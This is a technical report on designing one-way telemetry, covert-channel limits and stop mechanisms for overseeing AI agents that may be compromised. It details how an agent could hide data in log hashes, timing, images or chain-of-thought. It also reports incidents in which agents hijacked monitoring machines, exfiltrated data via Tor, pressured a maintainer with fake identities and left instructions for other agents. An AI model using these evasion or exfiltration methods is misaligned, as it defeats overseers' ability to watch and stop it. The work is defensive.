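*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) lists ways a compromised AI agent could hide data in an ordinary-looking message. The agent could insert invisible characters, replace a Latin "o" with an identical-looking Cyrillic one, vary the number of spaces, reorder the fields of a record, or choose between synonyms. These are *covert channels*. The agent could also encode data in the size or timing of its messages, which Metere calls *side channels*.

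A fixed format removes most of these options. The 64-byte log record described earlier has no spaces, synonyms or optional fields. But an AI system can still influence the recorded values through the actions it chooses. The action, package, result and download size can together carry about 58 bits per record. The download size accounts for 33 of those bits, since an agent could fetch a file of any length up to ten billion bytes. If the converter reports only which of ten size ranges the download falls into, that field carries about three bits.

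The hash can leak more information. An agent that can predict the rest of its log entry could try different wordings until the hash starts with chosen digits. Each extra bit doubles the number of attempts needed, but 20 bits take only about a million, which a computer can make in seconds. The converter can stop this by adding a random number to the entry before hashing it and storing that number at the site for later inspections.

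If the AI system takes over the converter, it can fill the whole hash field with stolen data, because any 32 bytes could be a valid hash. The amount it can leak then depends much more on the number of records than on their format. At 100,000 records a second, the hash field alone would carry 25.6 megabits a second, enough to leak a terabyte in less than four days. At ten records a second, leaking a terabyte would take 99 years.

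The rate limit that protects the monitor from flooding therefore also slows theft, whether it is in a separate device in front of the diode or in the transmitter itself. A serial transmitter that can send only 960 bytes a second would take 33 years to send a terabyte, whatever software controlled it, but it could still carry seven signed log records a second.

To prevent signalling by timing, the capping device can release records at fixed intervals and send meaningless filler when it has none. Metere found that rounding sending times to a grid left about a fifth of the timing channel open, while a constant rate closed it. Random delays are less demanding, but they only reduce the leak. A constant rate can create a queue. If an agent generates 6,000 trivial records and the link releases ten a second, the next record waits ten minutes, so the device should send records of the most serious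 types of action first.

Someone should also check how much data crosses the diode. GCSB's *Diodes* (2025), a section of New Zealand's security manual, states that agencies should monitor the volume to confirm that it matches expectations and because a sudden change may indicate an attack. A patient thief can stay within the normal variation. If a site sends ten gigabytes on a typical day and the total varies by 5%, an extra half a gigabyte a day would attract no attention. Stealing a terabyte at that rate would take five and a half years, or four months if the data were compressed 16-fold. A volume check also misses hidden data that replaces ordinary records instead of adding to them.

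Metere's *capacity ledger* is an attempt to count the hidden data more directly. Each destination has an allowance of bits that refills at a fixed rate. A scanner estimates the most that each message could be hiding and deducts that amount. Base64, a common way to write binary data as letters and digits, can carry six bits per character, so a 1,000-character block uses 6,000 bits of the allowance. Suppose the allowance starts full at 10,000 bits and refills at ten bits a second. The first such message leaves 4,000. A minute later the allowance has recovered to 4,600, so a second message of the same size has to wait another 140 seconds. Over a full day, at most about 108 kilobytes of possible hidden data could get out, plus whatever was in the allowance at the start.

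The scanner overestimates on purpose, so the ledger will also delay harmless attachments. Many of the log entries an overseer most wants to read, such as an unexplained block of encoded text, would be among those delayed most.

To find out how much still gets through, Metere built encoders that hide random bits and decoders that try to recover them after the defences have done their work. If X is a hidden bit and Y is the decoder's answer, the leak is their *mutual information*:

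I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) ÷ (p(x) p(y))]

The sum runs over the four combinations of hidden bit and recovered bit. If the hidden bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1, it equals one when the decoder is always right and zero when its answers are independent of the hidden bits.

In the default mode, the defences cut the capacity of the text channels by an average of 60.2%. They completely closed the channels that used invisible characters, look-alike letters and field order. Channels that used spaces, punctuation, synonyms and base64 kept their full capacity, although the system flagged every attempt. With every defence switched on, the measured leak fell to zero.

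That zero covers only the encoders in the test, with 20 trials for each text channel, and an attacker would look for an encoder that Metere had not thought of. Some channels cannot be closed. An agent that sends images can vary the brightness of each one, and forcing them all to the same brightness would ruin them. Metere instead sorts images into eight brightness levels, which limits this channel to three bits per image. Whenever an agent decides whether to send a message, that decision can itself convey a bit.

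Metere assumes that the attacker controls the agent but not the computer that runs the defences. OpenAI's agents took over such computers in July 2026, so the ledger should be in a separate device. The stronger defences also change the text, by replacing words with synonyms or having another model rephrase the whole message. This is acceptable for a customer email, but it destroys the exact wording of a log, which an investigator may need as evidence. The site can keep the original and send a commitment to it with the rewritten version.

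### Signals that bypass the cable

An AI system or dishonest operator might avoid the telemetry link altogether and signal through the building. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys the physical routes for a datacenter whose owner may be cheating on an AI treaty:

| Route | Countermeasures |
|---|---|
| Radio waves and light | Metal enclosures, metal sheets between racks, jammers and listening antennas |
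| Hidden optical fibre | Inspections, including taking equipment apart |
| Sound through air, metal or cooling water | Physical breaks, added noise, sensors, and searches for hidden transmitters |
| Electrical signals in power cables | Filters, with deliberate noise at the frequencies the filters let through |
| Electrical signals in pipes, cooling water and metal racks | Grounding the pipes and water, and separating racks from the enclosure |
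| Devices that people carry in or out | Guards, cameras and unannounced inspections |

MIRI accepts a leak of a few kilobits a second rather than trying to block every bit. At five kilobits a second, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, stored at one byte each, would take more than three years to leak. Accepting this rate makes the defences much cheaper. The rate suits a treaty inspector who is looking for stolen weights or secret training runs, but it is far too high for protecting passwords. The same physical routes can also carry signals into the building, so an inspector who finds one should add it to the list of return paths.

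### Richer telemetry makes a wider leak

Every restriction on the telemetry also limits what the monitor can see. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors that saw only a model's actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read its chain of thought. But a chain of thought is long, free-form text that the model writes itself, which makes it close to ideal for hiding data. Even without hidden data, it can expose secrets. Davies and Bearman note that competitors could train their own models on raw reasoning, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They recommend limiting access to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the company.

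The size of the conflict depends on how much text the overseer wants. Suppose a site runs 500 agents and each writes 200 characters of reasoning a second. In the worst case, a hijacked collector fills the entire stream with stolen data:

| What the site sends | Data rate | Time to leak a terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| All the reasoning | 800 kilobits a second | 116 days |
| One 128-byte packet per agent every ten seconds | 51 kilobits a second | 5 years |
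| The packets and a random 1% of the reasoning | 59 kilobits a second | 4.3 years |

Adding a small sample of reasoning to the numerical records adds little data and is a good way to find behavior that an agent repeats. If an agent reveals bad intentions in 300 separate passages, a 1% sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it reveals them in only one passage, the chance is 1%.

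The site can improve those odds by also sending passages that accompany unusual actions, up to a daily limit. A program at the site has to pick these passages. An AI system that works out how the program chooses could take unusual actions on purpose to get more text out, so the daily limit should hold even when the program flags everything as suspicious.

Alternatively, a monitor at the site could read all the reasoning and send out only its verdicts. That nearly closes the leak, but it exposes the monitor and its rules to the AI system again. It would be a poor choice for an overseer who has already seen the AI system break out of its own machine, and a better one for a company mainly worried about what its auditor might learn.

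The value of reasoning text may also be falling. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable and better able to control its own chain of thought. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning remains legible.

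Davies and Bearman propose a measurement to help an overseer decide whether to send the reasoning text. The developer runs the same monitor on the same test cases three times, giving it the actions alone, the reasoning alone, and everything. If the reasoning lets the monitor catch many more dangerous actions, it probably justifies a wider link and stricter controls at the far end. If the difference is small, the overseer should send the numbers and leave the text at the site.

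## Stopping and maintaining a system without an inbound control channel

The overseer can't send requests over a diode, so reasoning text that stays at the site is out of reach until somebody fetches it. An ordinary connection would let the overseer request it in seconds. With a diode, the overseer also needs another route to change what the collector gathers, repair the collector or stop the AI system.

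### What the overseer gives up

Missing detail is the easiest loss to recover from, as long as the site stores what it does not send. The 500-agent site described earlier produces 8.6 gigabytes of reasoning text a day, or about three terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. An inspector can collect the passages behind an alarm on the next visit and check them against hashes that the site sent out at the time. A week's wait is usually acceptable in an investigation, but not when an analyst has to decide the same night whether an agent is dangerous.

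Changing what the collector gathers is harder to plan for, because the gaps tend to be ones nobody anticipated. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) gives two examples. In a pilot assessment inside Anthropic, METR found that the company's internal monitoring covered only traffic from Claude Code, its coding tool, and missed all calls by subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of a task. At OpenAI, the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. With a two-way connection, an engineer might close such a gap within the hour. Behind a diode, closing it requires a visit to the site, so the designer should have the collector gather more than anyone expects to need.

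A software flaw in the collector also remains until someone visits the site to fix it. The Witty worm appeared one day after the flaw it exploited became public, and few overseers could get an engineer to every site that fast. The diode stops attackers at the overseer's end from reaching the flaw, but it doesn't stop the AI system from reaching it.

### The case for a two-way link

An agent can delete a company's backups in a second, and a perfect record of the deletion will not restore them. Supporters of two-way oversight can argue that a monitor that cannot intervene may only record the harm.

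*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity test on seven models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. On the morning of 28 July 2026, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had terminated every run and isolated the machines involved. If staff had only been able to watch, the agent could have continued.

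However, the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, so most of the delay came before the alarm. The institute's general monitoring detected the traffic afterwards. AISI says real-time monitoring of the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and it is now introducing this. To block an action, a monitor has to send a signal back before the action happens, which it cannot do over a one-way link.

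Two-way oversight doesn't require a two-way monitoring link, because intervention can use a separate path. In July the monitoring raised the alarm and people stopped the runs, so the stop did not depend on the monitoring tool being able to send commands. A separate path can also be much simpler, since a stop command needs only one bit. A channel for querying and reconfiguring a collector has to accept long, complicated messages, any of which might exploit a flaw. An intruder who took over a stop-only path could halt the system but not reprogram it.

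This reply works well for stopping a system, but it is weaker for blocking single actions and for an investigation in progress, where each question depends on the previous answer. A stop also comes too late for anything that has already left the site. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. The institute had to work with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left there.

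### Monitoring after the fact at AI companies

AI companies already monitor their internal agents after the fact, without any diode. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, calls this *offline monitoring*. An AI model reads transcripts of what the agents have done and flags suspicious ones, and human reviewers then decide how to respond. If such a company moved its monitor behind a diode, it would lose little ability to detect misbehaviour, but it would take longer to stop an agent after an alarm if its reviewers can currently do so from their desks.

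Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitoring with *synthetic attacks*, transcripts they construct to contain the kind of harm a misaligned AI might do. GovAI concludes that outsiders still can't judge how well the monitoring works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often a flagged transcript reaches a person, and later filters can discard some flagged transcripts. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of attacks, the filters pass on 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 70% of what they see. Only about half the attacks then lead to a response, although the published figure would be 90%.

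OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently. That is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

GovAI wants companies to publish the fraction of agents' output they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. It also wants the synthetic attacks to resemble real ones, since the other figures depend on them. The time to detection is especially important for an overseer behind a one-way link, because it determines how much an agent can do before anyone reacts.

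### Ways to stop the system

An overseer has at least five ways to stop an AI system without using the telemetry link:

| Path | Speed after the decision to stop | Who could misuse it | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to site staff | Minutes, or longer at night | Anyone who can impersonate the overseer | The system keeps running |
| Power or network cut-off | Seconds once someone reaches the switch | Anyone who can reach the switch | The system keeps running |
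| Hard-wired trip | Under a second after a reading passes its limit | Anyone who can tamper with the sensor, or an AI system that exceeds the limit on purpose | The system stops, if a broken wire counts as an alarm |
| Renewable permit | At most the time left on the last permit | Anyone who can block permits can stop the system, and anyone who can forge them can keep it running | The system stops if permits fail to arrive |
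| Second diode, pointing inward | Seconds | Anyone who steals the signing key | The system keeps running, and the overseer can see this in the telemetry |

Phoning staff to stop the system needs no extra equipment, and the person who answers can use judgement. But the shutdown then depends on that person, which is a problem if the overseer suspects the company rather than the AI, because that person works for the company. Someone imitating the overseer's voice could also order a shutdown or, worse, cancel one. Staff should therefore stop the system on modest evidence that the call is genuine, but restart it only after calling the overseer back on a number they already have.

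Staff can cut the network or the power. Cutting the network leaves the agent running but unable to affect other computers, and it preserves the contents of memory for investigators. Cutting the power stops the agent but erases most of that evidence. Staff should usually cut the network first, unless the agent could do serious damage inside its own site.

A *hard-wired trip* is a circuit that cuts the power or network when a measurement passes a fixed limit, such as 50 gigabytes of outgoing data in a day. The safest design requires a steady current to keep the system on, so that a broken wire or failed power supply stops it. In many nuclear reactors, for example, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and the rods fall in when the current stops. A trip acts faster than any of the other paths, but it can respond only to quantities that a simple circuit can measure.

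A *renewable permit* is a short message that allows the system to keep running for a limited time. A device at the site, here called the *gate*, stops the agents when the last permit expires, so the overseer can stop the system by not sending another. Cutting the incoming cable would block a stop command and leave the agents running, but in a system that needs permits, it would stop them once the last permit expires.

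The gate can control the power, the network cable or the gateway between the agents and their tools. It has to be a separate device, because an agent with administrator access could remove a permit check that ran on the agents' own server.

### How many actions fit into the delay

Suppose an agent takes one action every two seconds. Telemetry about a harmful action takes 10 seconds to arrive, and the monitor needs 30 seconds to analyse it. Paging someone who can make the decision takes 300 seconds, and site staff need another 300 to operate the cut-off. The total is:

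10 + 30 + 300 + 300 = 640 seconds

The agent can take about 320 actions in that time. Faster telemetry would barely help, because people account for 600 of the 640 seconds.

Five minutes is a reasonable allowance for trained staff who are already close by. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of rules for protecting AI systems from the most capable state attackers, adopts the intrusion-alarm response times that US intelligence facilities use: 5 minutes where sensitive material is in the open, and 15 where staff have locked it away. If staff took 15 minutes to reach the cut-off, the agent could take about 620 actions. Deciding to use the cut-off can take far longer than reaching it. At OpenAI on 19 July, responders began stopping evaluations five and a half hours after the first alarm, long enough for about 10,000 actions at this pace.

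Now suppose that the overseer sends 60-second permits, and a program withholds the next one as soon as the monitor raises an alarm. In the worst case, the last permit left just before the alarm:

10 + 30 + 60 = 100 seconds

That limits the agent to about 50 actions. On average, half of the last permit's time has already passed, so the agent takes about 35.

Automatic withholding turns every false alarm into a stoppage. The pair of monitors described earlier raised 2,980 false alarms a day when either could raise one, which would stop the system every 29 seconds. Requiring both to agree would still stop it 20 times a day, and if each stoppage lasted ten minutes, the agents would be idle for more than three hours a day. So the program should withhold permits only for a short list of alarms that are seldom false, such as an attempt to alter the collector. For the rest, it should page a person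 who can withhold the permit from a desk. This takes up to 400 seconds, enough time for 200 actions, but is still better than sending someone to a switch.

Even the first of those fifty actions could do serious harm, such as deleting the backups. To help prevent this, the gate can hold certain actions for two minutes before letting them through. The collector reports each request immediately, which leaves time for the monitor to raise an alarm and for the permit to run out before the hold ends. This prevents the action without an inbound message to approve or reject it. If one action in 100 is held, and the agent waits each time, the average action takes 3.2 seconds instead of two. However, engineers have to list the dangerous actions in advance, and an agent may find a harmful one that they left out.

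### Permits that go missing

A system that needs a permit every minute needs 1,440 a day. If each one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting lost, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false stop in a day is:

1 − 0.9999¹⁴⁴⁰ ≈ 13%

That is about one false stop a week. The overseer can nearly eliminate false stops by making each permit last three minutes, so that the system stops only after three losses in a row. But an agent can then run for up to 220 seconds after a harmful action, long enough to take about 110 actions.

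Sending permits more often is a better answer to brief losses. If the overseer sends a 60-second permit every 20 seconds, a false stop still requires three losses in a row, and the limit stays at about 50 actions:

| Permit sent every | Each permit lasts | Chance of a false stop in a day | Most actions before a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 13% | 50 |
| 60 seconds | 180 seconds | About 1 in 700 million | 110 |
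| 20 seconds | 60 seconds | About 1 in 230 million | 50 |

Real links also fail for longer periods. If the computer that sends the permits takes two minutes to restart, both arrangements with 60-second permits will stop the system, and only the three-minute permit will keep it running. The overseer has to decide how long an outage the system should survive, and accept that an agent could act for at least that long after the overseer decides to stop it. A real permit should also last a few seconds longer than its nominal time to allow for late delivery.

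The program that issues permits should do so only while it is receiving the site's heartbeats. Otherwise, an AI system that silenced its telemetry would keep receiving permits and could run unobserved. If the program stops issuing permits after three missed heartbeats, which take 30 seconds, and the last permit lasts another 60, the system can run unobserved for about 90 seconds.

Permits also need protection from forgery, and a method that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport published for passwords in 1981 suits them well. The overseer chooses a secret random number, hashes it, hashes the result, and so on, once for every permit the site will need that year. An engineer installs the final value in the gate. The overseer then issues the earlier values as permits, in reverse order, and the gate hashes each one to check that it produces the last value it accepted. If a permit goes missing,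 the gate hashes the next one twice. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so even an intruder who reads the gate's memory and every past permit cannot make the next one.

This method also prevents the overseer's side from sending hidden messages, because the engineer already fixed the contents of every permit during the visit. Some common digital signatures, by contrast, include a random number in which a hijacked issuing program could hide data for the AI system.

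The gate needs its own clock so that it can accept each permit only during that permit's time slot and reject late ones. Without a clock, an intruder on the incoming line could delay every permit by an hour, and the system would then keep running for an hour after the overseer stopped sending them.

A permit protects against a broken link, a crashed monitor or an absent overseer, but it does not help if an AI system deceives the monitor, because the monitor will reach the wrong verdict and the permits will keep coming.

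### A second diode that carries a few messages in

Permits have to enter the site somehow, and a second diode pointing inward is one way. It could carry a few other messages as well, such as:

- stop all agents, or one named agent
- send the full reasoning of one agent for the next hour
- restart the agents after a stop

Adding an incoming link restores much of what the overseer gave up, but it also makes the site two-way, so the designer has to avoid the software-managed pair of opposite diodes that the NCSC warns against. The incoming messages need the same kind of fixed format and hardware check as the telemetry. The overseer can use them only to choose between behaviours that engineers have already installed. The incoming fibre should end at the gate or a separate controller, as the challenge line in Cankaya's treaty design ends at the auditing computers.

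With 500 agents, that list allows about 1,500 different messages, so each can convey at most 11 bits. The contents of ten messages a day would give the AI system at most 110 bits a day about what the overseer suspects. The system can learn some of this anyway by noticing which agents stop.

One authorised person should be able to stop the system, but restarting it should require two people to sign. The second signature makes it harder for one corrupt or deceived employee to release a dangerous agent. Requiring two signatures for a stop could delay it by minutes while someone looks for a colleague. In a security rule that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tells organisations to consider this risk of dual authorisation where safety needs an immediate response.

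Requests for detail also need a limit. An intruder with the signing key could request every agent's reasoning, and an AI system that had hidden secrets in that text would get them out faster. The rate limit in front of the outgoing diode should apply regardless of any incoming request.

The overseer gets no acknowledgment of a message sent inward but can see its effect in the telemetry. If an agent is still producing records 20 seconds after a stop message, the overseer can resend the message, withhold the next permit, or call the site.

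### Maintaining a collector that nobody can log in to

Someone who visits a site to repair the collector brings a computer or storage device that has been used elsewhere. The NCSC guidance gives the example of an infected laptop spreading malware through a production network. It also advises organisations to administer a system from a device they trust at least as much as the system itself. For a collector, that means a laptop used for nothing else and locked up between visits.

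In Thiergart and colleagues' design, the computers that hold an AI model's weights sit in isolated *weight enclaves*, which run only approved programs. All code must pass its tests and be signed before it enters, and nobody may write or try out code inside. Two authorised people must be present in the surrounding secure area at all times. Under such rules, an engineer who finds that an update does not work can't fix it on the spot, but has to restore the old version, leave, and return with a new one that has passed its tests.

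The collector should keep its previous software beside the new version. A second collector is better, because engineers can update one while the other keeps sending, and the overseer can compare the two streams for a few days before the engineers update the other. Before leaving, the engineers should phone the overseer to confirm that records are arriving and passing the checker, since they can't verify this at the site.

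The NCSC recommends *just-in-time access*, in which a connection exists only while someone needs it. A maintenance cable that engineers plug in for one hour a month is connected 0.14% of the time. Pausing the agents during that hour is also sensible, because they can't use the cable while they aren't running.

Some faults are predictable. A collector with a one-year signing certificate will go silent when the certificate expires unless someone visits to renew it, even if the hardware still works. A four-terabyte disk will fill in about 15 months if the site stores 8.6 gigabytes of reasoning a day. The heartbeat can include the free disk space and the certificate's expiry date, which adds a few bytes and gives the overseer time to plan a visit.

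### A data centre designed for these limits

Most AI sites change their software constantly, so these restrictions would be expensive. RAND instead proposes building data centres designed for them. These *secure inference data centres* would run trained models for users. To keep out the most advanced state attackers, they would use diodes and strictly divide the system into separate parts. For the most critical components, engineers would use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a design meets its specification. Information would still enter and leave the centres, because they have to accept questions and return answers.

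RAND accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access as trade-offs. It acknowledges that these limits rule out general use and recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says builders could start today with proven technology, and it recommends detailed designs and prototypes next.

When a system's software stays unchanged for years, engineers don't have to deliver frequent updates, and an inspector can keep comparing the software with the same approved copy. But any flaw that everyone missed also remains, which is why designers put effort into keeping features to a minimum and proving components correct.

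*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a slide presentation from March (Comer and Young, 2026), covers the trade-offs of protecting an AI data centre from a state attacker in more detail. Comer and Young began with the steps the data centre had to perform, removed every feature it didn't need, and then defined what each remaining controller was allowed to do. They chose fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs, minimal staff on site, and a service that tolerates delays and runs intermittently. Comer works at RAND, and several of these choices match the limits in the August report. In their view, adding controls to general-purpose equipment has limited upside.

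Permits suit an intermittent service, because a false stop once a week would matter little to users who already expect interruptions. A site with minimal staff should have an automatic gate or a hard-wired trip rather than rely on a phone call, since there may be nobody to answer it. An emergency service would need more care, because a disaster could damage the link that carries the permits and stop the service when its users may be least able to tolerate it.

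The approach also suits a question-answering model much better than it suits research agents. Thiergart and colleagues expect AI systems to write and run their own experiments, which is impossible with fixed software. Their design lets those experiments run in confined environments outside the weight enclaves, on a wider network that is still cut off from the outside world. This protects the weights, but the agents' new, unreviewed code runs in the less restricted part of the system. An overseer concerned about the agents' behavior, rather than weight theft, needs telemetry and a way to stop the agents there as well. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues leaves measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI to later versions.

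### Planning how to cut the site off

The last of the NCSC principles for industrial plants is to establish an isolation plan, which sets out how to cut a site off from outside influences during an attack. An AI overseer might more often want to protect the outside world from the site, but would have to disconnect many of the same cables.

The guidance describes three strategies for isolating a site. A site with few internal barriers must remove all external connections, by unplugging them or by changing network rules on a secure, up-to-date device. A site with separate, well-controlled connections can cut only the affected ones, such as a compromised supplier's access. A site with hardware-enforced links may be able to keep those running and cut everything else. The overseer can keep monitoring an otherwise isolated site if its telemetry leaves through a diode.

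This is one of the best practical reasons to use a diode, because with an ordinary two-way connection an overseer would have to choose between containing the system and observing it. The NCSC adds that the receiving end may need extra checks during isolation to confirm that values stay within expected ranges.

Its advice assumes the threat comes from outside. When the AI system is the suspect, the rate limit on the telemetry must stay in place during isolation, and the overseer should replace any passwords or keys the agents could have read.

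Permits deliberately make the AI system depend on a message from outside, whereas the NCSC wants critical systems to work independently of anything outside where possible, so that operators can isolate them without causing harm. If staff unplug every incoming cable to keep an attacker out, the agents will stop within a minute. The overseer of a coding agent probably wants that. For an AI system that helps to run a hospital or a power network, the plan needs to include either a manual way of working that staff have practised or a permit issuer inside the isolated area.

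An organisation with several sites also needs a plan for the failure of a system they share. OpenAI's agents spread through a shared package server, and isolating one research cluster would not have stopped agents elsewhere from using that server. The NCSC recommends identifying in advance which data flows must continue during a large-scale isolation because losing them could create unsafe conditions.

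The plan should also cover supplier contracts. Once the site is isolated, a supplier that normally provides support over the network may have to send someone in person, and the contract should say how soon. Some sites also keep *break-glass* accounts, which bypass the usual controls in a safety emergency. The NCSC wants any attempt to use one to trigger the most serious kind of alarm. The collector can send that alarm through the diode even when every other connection is down.

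The NCSC advises operators to test the plan regularly. Drills also show how long each step takes. The guesses of 300 seconds for paging and 300 for the cut-off in the earlier example might turn out to be 90 and 1,200 on a Sunday night. Drills that involve people are too disruptive to run often, so they provide limited evidence of reliability. After 12 successful monthly drills, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. An overseer can test an automatic gate every day by withholding the permit for one unimportant agent. After 300 consecutive successes, the failure rate for that kind of stop is probably no more than 1%.
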